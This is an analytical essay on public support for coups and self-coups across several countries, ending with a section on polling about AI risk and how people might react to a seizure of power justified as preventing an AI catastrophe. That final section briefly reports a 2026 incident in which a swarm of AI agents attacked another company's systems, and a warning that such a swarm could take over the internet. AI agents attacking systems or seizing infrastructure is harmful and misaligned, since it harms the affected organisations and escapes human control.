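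Turnout fell sharply, but Saied's vote shrank by only about an eighth. Part of the fall in turnout came from the authorities automatically registering more than two million people before the referendum, which enlarged the rolls. Most of the rest came from other voters staying home. Several parties boycotted the referendum, and by 2024 many of Saied's rivals were in prison or barred from running. The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies' *Tunisia* also describes growing protests and repression before the referendum and a dispute over its results.

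The low turnout suggests that by 2022 most of the 87% had stopped actively supporting Saied, and that many of them were merely acquiescing. It doesn't show how many of the people who stayed at home opposed him.

### Myanmar, February 2021

Myanmar's generals claimed that fraud had decided the election of November 2020. Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy had won about 83% of the contested seats, and the army's allied party about 7%. On 1 February 2021, the day the new parliament was due to meet, the army seized power, declared a one-year state of emergency and promised another election.

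Most people saw no sign of this emergency. Voters knew how they and their neighbours had voted, and independent observers had found no fraud large enough to change the result. The election is also the best measure of each side's support before the coup. The electoral system exaggerated the winner's lead, and many Rohingya and people in conflict areas could not vote, but neither problem could explain such a heavy defeat.

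No reliable poll measured opinion in the first weeks. The closest substitute is Mon and Yamada's June 2022 online experiment. Its respondents, who were mostly urban and highly educated, strongly preferred an elected government to the junta.

People's behavior is clearer evidence here than the polling. Doctors walked out within days, and teachers, railway workers and civil servants followed. Huge crowds marched in cities and small towns, and a general strike closed much of the country on 22 February. Soldiers and police killed hundreds of people in the first two months, and many opponents then took up arms. The party the crowds were defending had won a landslide three months before the protests, so the protests probably reflected majority opinion.

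### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He later said he declared it to "protect the nation" from the main opposition party, which he called a monster destroying the constitutional order (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The opposition had won a large majority in the National Assembly that April and used it to block his budget and impeach his officials. Koreans could see the deadlock, but the Council on Foreign Relations found no identifiable security threat to justify martial law.

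Yoon was already very unpopular, with 19% approval in a Gallup Korea poll published on 1 November (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). On the night he declared martial law, unarmed citizens and Assembly staff confronted soldiers at the parliament building, and 190 members got inside and voted unanimously to end it. Yoon gave way about six hours after declaring it. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* suggests that the soldiers' restraint was what stopped him.

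The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December by 204 votes to 85, four more than the required two-thirds (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The public at first favored impeachment by a wider margin than the Assembly did, but support for Yoon then recovered (The Asia Business Daily, *73.6% Support Impeachment of President Yoon*, 2024, and its reports on Gallup's polls of January and March 2025; The Korea Times, 2024; The Korea Times, 2025).

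| Dates | Pollster and sample | For removing Yoon | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2024 | Realmeter, 504 | 73.6% | 24.0% |
| 10–12 December 2024 | Gallup Korea, 1,002 | 75% | 21% |
| 7–9 January 2025 | Gallup Korea, 1,004 | 64% | 32% |
| February 2025 | Realmeter, 1,006 | 52% | 45.1% |
| 11–13 March 2025 | Gallup Korea, 1,001 | 58% | 37% |

Realmeter's first poll used automated calls, and fewer than 5% of the people it tried to reach took part, so the Gallup series is probably more reliable. Gallup found that opposition to Yoon's removal rose by 16 points in three months.

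Conservatives account for much of the change. The day after the declaration, 50.4% of them supported impeachment and 48.0% opposed it, according to The Asia Business Daily. A week later, only 38% of supporters of Yoon's party approved of his performance, the same outlet reported in *Yoon's Approval Rating Plummets to 11%*. By March, 72% of conservatives opposed his removal.

Part of that recovery may have come from a change in who took part in the polls. Only about one person in six agreed to answer Gallup's. If embarrassed conservatives refused to talk to pollsters in December and began talking to them again in January, support for Yoon would have appeared to rise even if nobody had changed their mind. The Asia Business Daily's *Significant Shifts in Party Approval Ratings* reports that support for Yoon's party jumped by ten points over the same period, which fits both this explanation and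 a real change of opinion.

Someone could think Yoon's declaration of martial law was a terrible mistake and still want him to stay in office because they didn't want the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, to become president. The Diplomat's *As Impeachment Verdict Nears, Yoon's Public Support Remains Dismal* (2025) attributes the recovery in Yoon's support partly to distrust of the opposition, and cites a January poll that put his approval at 40%.

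The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon on 4 April 2025. Lee won the presidential election in June with 49% of the vote, but 41% still voted for the candidate of Yoon's party.

### Why do people excuse their own side?

Political scientists explain behavior like that of Korea's conservatives by noting that voters can usually punish their own party for undemocratic conduct only by helping its opponents. Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* argues that the more voters dislike those opponents, the more abuse they will tolerate from their own party. Partisan loyalties also divided Egyptians in 2013, when views of the army's takeover depended heavily on how people had voted the year before.

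Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, measured how many people would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred over an undemocratic position. About 1,700 American voters chose between pairs of imaginary candidates whose party, policies and personal details varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. Those candidates lost about 11.7% of the vote on average. In realistic contests, where the two candidates differed as Democrats and Republicans usually do, the loss was about 3.5%, enough to decide only a close election.

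In Yale University's *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik said that if so few voters punish their own side in one of the world's oldest democracies, nobody should be surprised when voters in younger ones fail to stop an aspiring autocrat. South Korea is a partial counterexample. The day after its conservative president declared martial law, half of the country's conservatives wanted to impeach him, far more than the 3.5% of American voters who punish their own side. An open seizure may shock people in a way that a candidate's position on polling stations does not, though the shock in South Korea seems to have worn off within months.

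In later research, Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that Americans were less willing to put party ahead of democracy when several races appeared on the ballot, perhaps because they could reject one bad candidate and still support their party in the other races. With a self-coup, people can only accept or reject the whole thing. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes the overall evidence on partisan bias as mixed and reports a Polish study of another explanation, that voters have different ideas of what democracy requires.

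#### Fear that the other side will do it first

Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues argue in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023) that people also tolerate undemocratic conduct because they expect it from their opponents. In a survey of 1,973 Americans, Democrats and Republicans were more willing to break democratic norms the more they thought the other party's supporters would break them.

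That association could run in either direction, because people who favor dirty tactics may assume that everyone does. Braley and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, in which they showed people that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. They report that participants then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. An earlier version of the paper, *The Subversion Dilemma*, said only that the change in voting "may" occur.

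Later tests have produced conflicting results. In a 2024 trial of 25 interventions on about 32,000 Americans, correcting beliefs about the other party was among the more effective ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. But Dias and colleagues concluded from a replication the same year that such corrections don't work well enough to treat the problem. The evidence linking fear of opponents to excusing one's own side is therefore stronger than the evidence that these corrections help.

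Custodians often use this fear. Yoon said the opposition was destroying the constitution, and Myanmar's generals said its politicians had stolen an election. Such accusations help a custodian most when many followers already believe the worst of the other side. Yoon had a large conservative party to appeal to, while the generals' party had just won 7% of the seats. None of these experiments tested a takeover, so applying their results to one is a guess.

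### Would people let a president close the legislature?

The AmericasBarometer has asked since 2010 whether a president may close the legislature in "very difficult times". In Latin America and the Caribbean, the share who said yes started at 14.8%, stayed near that level until 2014, and then rose to 23.9% in 2018/19, according to WAPOR (2021), an international association of opinion researchers. At least half said yes in only one of the 18 countries covered by LAPOP's *Tolerance for Executive Coups, 2021*, El Salvador.

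Peru had the second-highest share, 44.6%, according to LAPOP's *Spotlight on Tolerance for Executive Coups in Peru*. That was down from almost 59% in early 2019, but part of the fall may be due to LAPOP's switch from face-to-face to telephone interviews because of the pandemic.

The Peruvian answers depended heavily on whether people trusted Congress. In 2019, LAPOP found that 63.4% of those with little trust in Congress would accept its closure, compared with 35.9% of those who trusted it. President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress that September, using a constitutional procedure that his opponents said did not apply. Oppenheimer, a Miami Herald columnist, quotes LAPOP's director as saying that the poll might explain why Vizcarra would probably survive the dispute.

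Opinions of the president also matter. Venezuela's opposition won control of the legislature in 2015, and LAPOP's *Venezuelans Oppose Closing the Legislature* (2017) found that 87% of Venezuelans rejected governing without it, rising to 94% among those who thought President Nicolás Maduro was doing a bad job. The question didn't name a president, but many respondents evidently had Maduro in mind. Voters who accept governing without a legislature in principle may still oppose an unpopular president doing it.

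### What separates the four cases?

| | Peru, 1992 | Tunisia, 2021 | Myanmar, 2021 | South Korea, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency claimed | Terrorism, drug trafficking, a corrupt and obstructive Congress | Unrest and a failing state | Election fraud | Subversion by the opposition |
| Could people see it? | Yes, in bombings and prices | Yes, in COVID-19 and the economy | No | They saw deadlock, but no security threat |
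| Standing of the custodian | 53% approval in Lima | Won 73% in the 2019 runoff | Allied party won 7% of seats | 19% approval |
| Standing of the legislature | 67% in Lima said it was handling the guerrillas badly | Widely disliked | Elected three months earlier in a landslide | Elected eight months earlier, with a large opposition majority |
| First polls | 80% approved of closing Congress (national, sample size unknown) | 87% in favor (900 people) | None in the first weeks | 73.6% for impeachment (504 people) |
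| What people did | Pro-government rallies, little resistance | Celebrations, then mostly acquiescence | Mass protests and strikes, then armed revolt | Confronted soldiers, then protested for impeachment |

The two seizures that won public support combined a visible emergency, a leader with a substantial following and a discredited legislature, while the two that met resistance had none of these. In Peru and Tunisia, support of 80% or more coexisted with anxiety about the future and a wish for constitutional rule to return.

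Because these conditions appear together, the four cases can't show which of them matters. Peruvians might have backed Fujimori even without the bombings, because they despised Congress, or they might have defended Congress if the streets had been safe. Separating these explanations would take a case in which a popular leader cited an emergency the public couldn't see, or a hated leader faced a real one. Experiments can vary a crisis on its own, but their imaginary leaders have no past for respondents to judge.

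Whether the seizure succeeded may also have influenced the polls. Koreans were judging a president who had already backed down, while Peruvians and Tunisians were judging one who was firmly in charge. Had Yoon's soldiers cleared the Assembly, some of the 75% might have kept quiet or decided that he had been right. Pollsters also asked different questions, about closing Congress in Peru and about removing the president in Korea.

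The choice of cases is also a problem, because choosing two successes and two failures makes it easy to find a difference between them afterwards. A fairer test would take every attempted seizure in a period, record the leader's and the legislature's standing in earlier polls, and only then look at the public's response.

In Peru, President Pedro Castillo announced in December 2022 that he was dissolving an unpopular Congress, which was about to vote on impeaching him on corruption charges. Officials resigned en masse, the top court declared the move unconstitutional, and the armed forces and police suggested they would not support him, according to The Japan Times (2022). Unlike Fujimori, Castillo had no guerrilla war or hyperinflation to point to, and he was much less popular. Hatred of Congress was not enough to save him, but his attempt collapsed so quickly that the public had almost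 no time to take a side.

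## Does public support help a seizure succeed, and how long does it last?

During a coup, public support seems to matter less than what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Crowds in the streets can change those expectations, but private opinions rarely can. Successful coups usually bring out cheering crowds. Later support is harder to measure because new rulers often restrict the protests, parties and elections through which people could show they had changed their minds.

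### Coups as a coordination problem

Peru's officials and soldiers had to decide whether to back President Castillo in 2022. Most soldiers face a similar choice in a military coup, since few helped to plan it and all have to pick a side quickly. In *Seizing Power*, Singh treats this as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what they expect the others to do. He drew on data about 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the choice is hard because officers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

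Suppose an officer gains *B* (a promotion, say) by joining a coup that succeeds and loses *C* (his freedom or his life) by joining one that fails. Staying out costs him nothing. If he thinks the chance of success is *p*, he expects joining to bring him *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive only if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

If *C* is three times *B*, he joins only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75%.

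Suppose every officer has this threshold, and the chance of success equals the share of the army that joins. If each officer expects 80% of the others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds. If each expects 70%, nobody joins and it fails. The army, its weapons and the public are identical in both cases.

Victorious plotters may also punish officers who didn't help. If an officer would lose *L* from this punishment, the threshold falls to *C* ÷ (*B* + *C* + *L*). With *C* three times *B* and *L* twice *B*, the threshold is 50%. An officer who fears a purge will therefore join on weaker evidence that the coup is winning.

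Plotters therefore try to look unstoppable. One method is to seize the main radio station and announce that nearly the whole army supports them, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. A review in Australian Outlook describes this as a bluff aimed at senior officers. Singh calls the bluff "making a fact".

### What crowds can tell an officer

Crowds could affect the same calculation. Suppose the officer with the 75% threshold starts by giving a coup a 60% chance. He believes that cheering crowds turn out in 80% of coups that are going to succeed and 30% of those that are going to fail. If he sees a cheering crowd, his estimate rises to:

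(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%.

He joins, but if the streets stay empty, the same calculation gives 30% and he stays in his barracks. A crowd protesting against the coup would probably lower his estimate further. If he knows the plotters paid the crowd, he learns nothing from it, but he may still join if he thinks other officers have been fooled.

A poll taken before the coup could also influence him by suggesting that civilians wouldn't resist. But a poll is much less visible than a crowded square, and he can't be sure his colleagues have read it.

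Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, built a mathematical model around this visibility. In the model, a protest combines what many citizens know about their leaders into a signal that all the officers and politicians considering a coup can see. They "overreact" to the signal, giving it more weight than its accuracy alone would justify, because each of them also learns from it what the others have seen. The model implies that protests should lead to coups more readily where the media are free, and the data supported this.

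Protests and coups might also occur together simply because weak governments are more likely to face both. *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* addresses this problem by using variation in rainfall, which plotters can't control. In 39 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2007, urban protests linked to rainfall made coup attempts more likely. This is better evidence that protests lead to coup attempts, but unusual rainfall can also ruin harvests and strain a government's budget, which might encourage a coup even without protests.

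Madagascar's 2025 coup fits the idea of protest as a signal. Three days before the takeover, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT joined the young protesters in the capital. But the general pattern may have weakened. Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, found that mass mobilization made coup attempts more likely for much of the twentieth century, and that this effect declined in the 1990s.

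Crowds can also turn out against a coup. In Venezuela in 2002, President Hugo Chávez's supporters surrounded the presidential palace, and loyal troops restored him within two days. In Turkey in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked people to take to the streets, where many confronted soldiers. Both coups failed, but much of the army stayed loyal in each case, so it is hard to say how much the crowds contributed.

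#### Singh's objection

Singh argues in a post for Good Authority that public opinion has almost no influence on coups. He says plotters are just as willing to act, and just as likely to succeed, when the public opposes them. The people he interviewed about ten coup attempts in Ghana had given little thought to how the population would react. Plotters are usually convinced that their cause is just and that most people will support them. Coups are also normally over before civilians can organize.

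Singh thinks the cheering mostly comes after everyone knows who won. Opponents of the old government celebrate, opportunists join them, and the government's supporters stay quiet. The crowd makes it look as if the public had demanded the coup.

His interviews are stronger evidence than his statistics. Most countries have no continuous polls for 1950 to 2000, so he used economic growth and democracy as substitutes for a government's popularity. Neither made coup attempts less likely or less successful. But a president can be hated while the economy is growing, and an elected one can be as unpopular as a dictator. The results show that growth and elections didn't protect governments from coups, but they are only indirect evidence about whether popularity did.

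The evidence on protests is compatible with what Singh heard in Ghana. Casper and Tyson studied protests that happened before a coup, when officers had time to notice them. The plotters Singh described ignored public opinion, but nobody was expressing it in the streets.

### Do attitudes predict coups?

In June 2014 a political scientist predicted that Lesotho's army was unlikely to intervene, because surveys showed that most people there supported democracy and rejected military rule. By the end of August the prime minister had fled to South Africa, saying the army had overthrown him. The apparent coup failed only because South Africa sent him home with a police escort, according to Good Authority. The political scientist later wrote that she had been "totally wrong" to rely on those surveys.

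Singh pointed out that Malians had also disliked military rule before their coup in 2012, yet 64% were satisfied with the coup's success. Opinion about military rule is therefore a poor guide to how people will receive a coup. Afrobarometer's question about leaders who abuse their power might be a better guide, since it is about a takeover.

The Round 9 results allow a rough test of whether public support helps a seizure succeed. In 24 of the 39 countries, most respondents accepted a takeover. According to Yekple and Mitkov, three of the 39 had successful coups between their interviews and 2026: Niger, Gabon and Madagascar. All three were among the 24.

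That looks impressive, but chance could easily produce it. If coups struck three of the 39 countries at random, the probability that all three would be among the 24 is:

(24 ÷ 39) × (23 ÷ 38) × (22 ÷ 37) = 22%.

No new coup succeeded in the other 21 countries where most people accepted a takeover, including Tanzania and Côte d'Ivoire. No one could have used the survey to predict where or when soldiers would act, though a plotter who read it might have expected little resistance in any of these countries.

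A country's past coups are a better guide. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* calls them one of three main factors in Singh's data, because an army that has staged one coup is much more likely to attempt another.

### Does support for democracy help it survive?

Even if public opinion can't predict individual coups, it might affect whether democracy lasts. In *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, Claassen (2019) combined 1,390 national surveys to estimate support for democracy in 135 countries over up to 29 years. He tested whether countries with more support in one year were more democratic the next, accounting for how democratic they had been before.

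In countries that were already democracies, the estimated effect of public support on democracy was about three times its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, so it was unlikely to be due to chance. In autocracies, it was less than half its standard error. Claassen concludes that public support does more to preserve democracy than to create it. But when he used another method to account for lasting differences between countries, the effect was slightly larger in autocracies, though much less certain. His results therefore don't clearly show that support matters more in democracies.

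Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, challenged even Claassen's main finding. Claassen had to estimate support in years without a survey. In South Africa, for example, he had polls for only 12 of the 22 years from 1996 to 2017. He then analyzed his estimates as if they were exact, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

Tai and colleagues repeated the analysis using the full range of plausible values for each country and year, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. They then increased the number of surveys to 1,889, which should have made a real effect easier to detect, but the estimates moved closer to zero. A later correction, *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty Corrigendum*, still finds no evidence for Claassen's related claim that support rises when democracy declines.

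Public support could still matter despite these findings. Tai and colleagues suggest that it may matter only over the long run, with elite decisions explaining most short-term changes. All these analyses also measure support for democracy in general, and people who support democracy in general can still accept a takeover.

### Do popular coups lead to democracy?

Coups that happen alongside mass protests are more likely to lead to democracy. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) studied coups from 1950 to 2019 using the Polity scale, which rates countries from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They counted a country as having mass protests if it had a large nonviolent campaign demanding a change of regime. About 13% of coups happened in the same calendar year as such a campaign.

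Adding up the coefficients in their results gives the following predicted changes in a country's score in the year of the event:

| Event | Countries scoring below 7 | All countries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coup, no mobilization | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Successful coup with mobilization | +1.7 | +0.1 |
| Failed coup, no mobilization | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Failed coup with mobilization | +2.3 | +2.2 |
| Mobilization, no coup | +1.1 | +1.1 |

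A successful coup without mobilization makes a country less democratic. In countries that score below 7, many of which hold elections, a successful coup with mobilization makes the country more democratic. When the analysis includes full democracies, a successful coup with mobilization has almost no effect on democracy on average, and mobilization alone increases it more. The democratic gain from coups with mobilization therefore applies mainly to coups against dictators and partly democratic governments.

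Dahl and Gleditsch think mobilization works as a threat. A coup reveals that the regime is divided, so its leaders can't be sure that soldiers would obey an order to shoot protesters. Offering elections is then safer than risking an uprising.

Demonstrations in favor of the new rulers pose no such threat. They may even help a junta stay in power by showing officers who are considering removing it that it has supporters. In Niger, M62, a coalition of civil society groups, held rallies for the 2023 coup that were larger than the earlier ones for President Bazoum, according to the Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug*. The soldiers had little reason to offer these supporters an election.

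However, crowds that welcome a coup can later make demands of its leaders. Portugal's 1974 coup ended a long dictatorship, but its leaders had not set out to create a democracy. Huge crowds celebrated, and anti-communist rallies the following year strengthened the moderates in the army, who moved the country towards elections. In Zimbabwe in 2017, the army encouraged people to demonstrate against President Robert Mugabe when he wouldn't resign. Dahl and Gleditsch suggest that protests are harder to stop once they have been allowed. But when people in Zimbabwe's capital protested against Mugabe's successors the next year, soldiers fired on them.

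Protests against the old government may no longer be enough to bring about democracy either. Mass protests against President Keïta preceded Mali's 2020 coup, and Mali still has a military government. Dahl and colleagues found that mobilization made transitions to democracy more likely only from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, with no detectable effect before or after. Their analysis ends in 2019 and doesn't look separately at protests that accompany coups, but it gives reason to doubt that the earlier result applies to the coups of the 2020s.

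### How long does support last?

Most coup leaders don't hold power for long. Dahl and Gleditsch report that fewer than 70% are still in office the following year, fewer than half after two years, and fewer than a quarter after six. These figures don't measure how long the public supported these leaders, since rival officers may remove a popular leader and a hated one may stay in power for decades.

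After a takeover, people may stop supporting the new rulers, or they may have opposed them all along but lack a safe way to say so. The two are easy to confuse. In Egypt, support for the army's removal of Morsi fell within months, while in Tunisia turnout collapsed but President Saied kept most of his votes. Thailand held several votes under different conditions after its 2014 coup, which makes it easier to tell the two apart.

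#### Thailand after 2014

Thailand's army took power in May 2014 after six months of protests against the government of Yingluck Shinawatra. The army had overthrown her brother, Thaksin, in 2006, but the family remained popular. Thaksin's allies won the next election, and Yingluck's party, Pheu Thai, came to power in 2011 with 48% of the vote.

Polls in the first months reported widespread satisfaction with the junta. But respondents were living under martial law, and soldiers were summoning critics for questioning. The junta banned political gatherings of five or more people. Its leader, General Prayuth Chan-ocha, spoke of elections in about 15 months, then postponed them until 2019.

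| Vote | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional referendum, August 2016 | Ban on political gatherings, prison terms for some criticism of the draft | 61% yes, on a turnout of 59% |
| Election, March 2019 | Parties could campaign, but the junta chose the Senate, which helped pick the prime minister | 24% for the party backing Prayuth |
| Election, May 2023 | Same constitution, freer campaign | 14% for Prayuth's new party and his old one combined |

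Only about a third of registered voters voted for the junta's constitution in the referendum, and some of them probably wanted to bring elections closer, so the result is weaker evidence of public endorsement than it appears. The drop from 61% in 2016 to 24% in 2019 doesn't show that support collapsed, because the questions were different and opponents couldn't campaign freely in 2016.

The fall between 2019 and 2023 is better evidence that Prayuth was losing supporters, because people could vote against him both times, but the voting rules changed between the two elections and some conservatives moved to other parties. In 2023, Move Forward, a reformist party strongly opposed to the army's role in politics, won 38% and Pheu Thai won 29%.

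Protests are a much less reliable measure. Tens of thousands of young people demonstrated in 2020 to demand Prayuth's resignation and a new constitution. The police used water cannon and prosecuted many of the organizers, and the protests had largely faded by the end of 2021. Anyone who judged by how few protests there were in 2022 would have badly underestimated the vote against him in 2023.

The 2023 election showed what voters thought, but the institutions the army had created outlasted its popularity and kept voters from freely choosing their government. The senators appointed under the junta blocked Move Forward's candidate for prime minister, and Pheu Thai then formed a coalition that included the two pro-army parties.

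#### A short intervention or a long one?

People who accept takeovers mostly want civilian rule back, but by March 2026 none of the African coups since 2020 had led to it. Between 2002 and 2020, African coup leaders held power for a median of only 22 days before handing it over, according to research that Yekple and Mitkov cite. More recently, the coup leaders in Chad and Gabon held elections that kept them in power. Gabon's leader put loyalists in charge of drafting a new constitution, left the army and won more than 90% of the vote. Some coup leaders do still promise a handover, contrary to what Yekple and Mitkov write. Madagascar's promised elections within two years, and Guinea-Bissau's announced a one-year transition. But the public has little power to enforce such promises.

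#### Madagascar after October 2025

Madagascar's new rulers are still within their October 2027 deadline. Crowds celebrated when the army took over, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina became president on 17 October 2025. Within days he appointed a prime minister, and members of the youth movement that had led the protests complained that he had not consulted them. Their objection to how he used his power doesn't mean they regretted President Rajoelina's fall.

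Polling can't yet show whether his support has lasted, because Afrobarometer's Round 10 interviews took place before the coup. Afrobarometer plans to cover up to 40 countries in Round 11, in 2026 and 2027. If Madagascar is among them, the results could show whether the 60% who accepted a takeover in principle are more or less willing to accept one after experiencing it.

Gabon is one of the first two countries in Round 11. If opposition to military rule there has recovered from its collapse after the 2023 coup, some of the earlier enthusiasm was probably relief at the end of the old government. If opposition is still low, the new survey alone won't show whether people are content or just careful about what they say, because the man who led the coup is now the elected president.

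## How might people respond to a seizure justified as preventing an AI catastrophe?

No published survey appears to have asked people whether they would accept such a seizure, so nobody knows how they would respond. The closest evidence comes from polls about AI, nearly all of them American, and from earlier takeovers and experiments that involved other justifications. It suggests that a seizure based only on a warning would divide the public or meet resistance. A seizure could be popular for a while if AI had already visibly killed or injured many people. Much would depend on who carried it out, because many Americans fear AI but few trust the people who build it.

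The closest survey question was about using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 45% of respondents opposed this and 35% supported it. Republicans, whose party held the presidency under Donald Trump, supported it by 54% to 29%, while Democrats opposed it by 57% to 28%. The polling firm surveyed 1,976 US adults online on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes positions on technology policy.

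That still falls short of a custodial seizure, because a government can use emergency laws without breaking the constitution. The poll also took place during a dispute in which the US military was threatening Anthropic, an AI developer that restricted how its models could be used. The emergency laws would have overridden those restrictions, which is almost the opposite of preventing a catastrophe. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

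### How many people fear an AI catastrophe?

The answer depends heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but only 38% were "very concerned".

Questions about how likely the disaster is produce lower numbers. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, a total of 37%, while another 26% saw a moderate risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a similar result from an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the following month, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. About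 a third of Americans therefore seem to consider the danger serious, and another third or so seem uneasy about it.

Americans worry more about other effects of AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. AI is also a much lower priority for Americans than everyday problems. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 21% put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. Navigator also publishes guidance on political messaging, but this result does little to help the case for AI regulation.

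#### Before and after the AI agent incidents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 a swarm of agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and other hacks came to light over the following weeks. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6–12 months.

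Two polls asked about the pace of AI development. YouGov interviewed Americans for The Economist in late July, just as the first incidents were becoming public. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by The Associated Press and the research center NORC. The table compares both polls with questions that Navigator and Quinnipiac asked more than once.

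| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI advancing too fast? | 63% yes, July (YouGov) | 64% yes, October (AP-NORC) |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | About the same as in September, March (Quinnipiac) | 53% more harm, September (Quinnipiac) |
| Do you want more regulation of AI? | 60% yes, December 2025 (Navigator) | 66% yes, October (Navigator) |
| Is AI a top-five issue? | 7% yes, December 2025; 11%, August (Navigator) | 16% yes, September; 21%, October (Navigator) |

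People's opinions of AI changed little, but many more came to think politicians should deal with it. Most of that rise happened between August and October, when executives and researchers were issuing public warnings, so the warnings may have had more effect than the attack itself. These polls also can't show how people would react to mass harm, since the attack hit a company and most Americans wouldn't have noticed it without news coverage.

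Many people already wanted more AI regulation before the summer. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

#### Differences by party and country

Fear of extinction from AI has become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The most frightened people are spread more evenly. In the Politico poll, 17% on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

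There is very little comparable evidence from other countries, though YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain. None of these polls covers Mali, Peru or the other countries where researchers have learned most about acceptance of takeovers, and Americans have usually been less accepting than people in those countries. Estimates of acceptance from those countries therefore can't simply be combined with fears of AI measured elsewhere.

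### What do people want done, and by whom?

Most Americans want AI development slowed, but the share who want it halted varies with the options pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% favored a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% preferred to slow down and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. YouGov found very little support for stopping AI completely in a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) links this low support to the widespread belief that the country must develop AI faster than China.

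Regulation is much more popular than a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A poll for a Harvard research center found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also found that a majority supported safety measures, which were more popular than either an outright ban or leaving the industry alone. The institute campaigns for such measures, and it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June, before the incidents. Its result therefore deserves some caution, but Quinnipiac's is similar.

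People may also accept a good deal of government control over AI companies. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 69% support for forcing the companies to give half their stock to a public wealth fund. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) seems to describe the same survey but calls the respondents employees, so the figure may not represent all adults. Taking half of a company's shares is also very different from sending soldiers to its data centers.

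#### Whom do people trust?

Few Americans trust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders and 24% had some or a lot. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 for its *National AI Toplines* (2025). It found that 70% distrusted technology companies to give safety enough priority and only 12% trusted them. Even among Republicans, who are usually warier of regulation, 58% distrusted them. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) also reports that distrust of the big technology companies crosses party lines.

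The government isn't an obvious alternative. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party handled it better than the other. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. People seem to judge the government's ability partly by who runs it.

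Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most to make decisions about AI. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with 22%, followed by the military and AI companies with 14% each, and 25% weren't sure. Navigator's percentages were higher because it let people choose three bodies to regulate AI. In that poll, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies.

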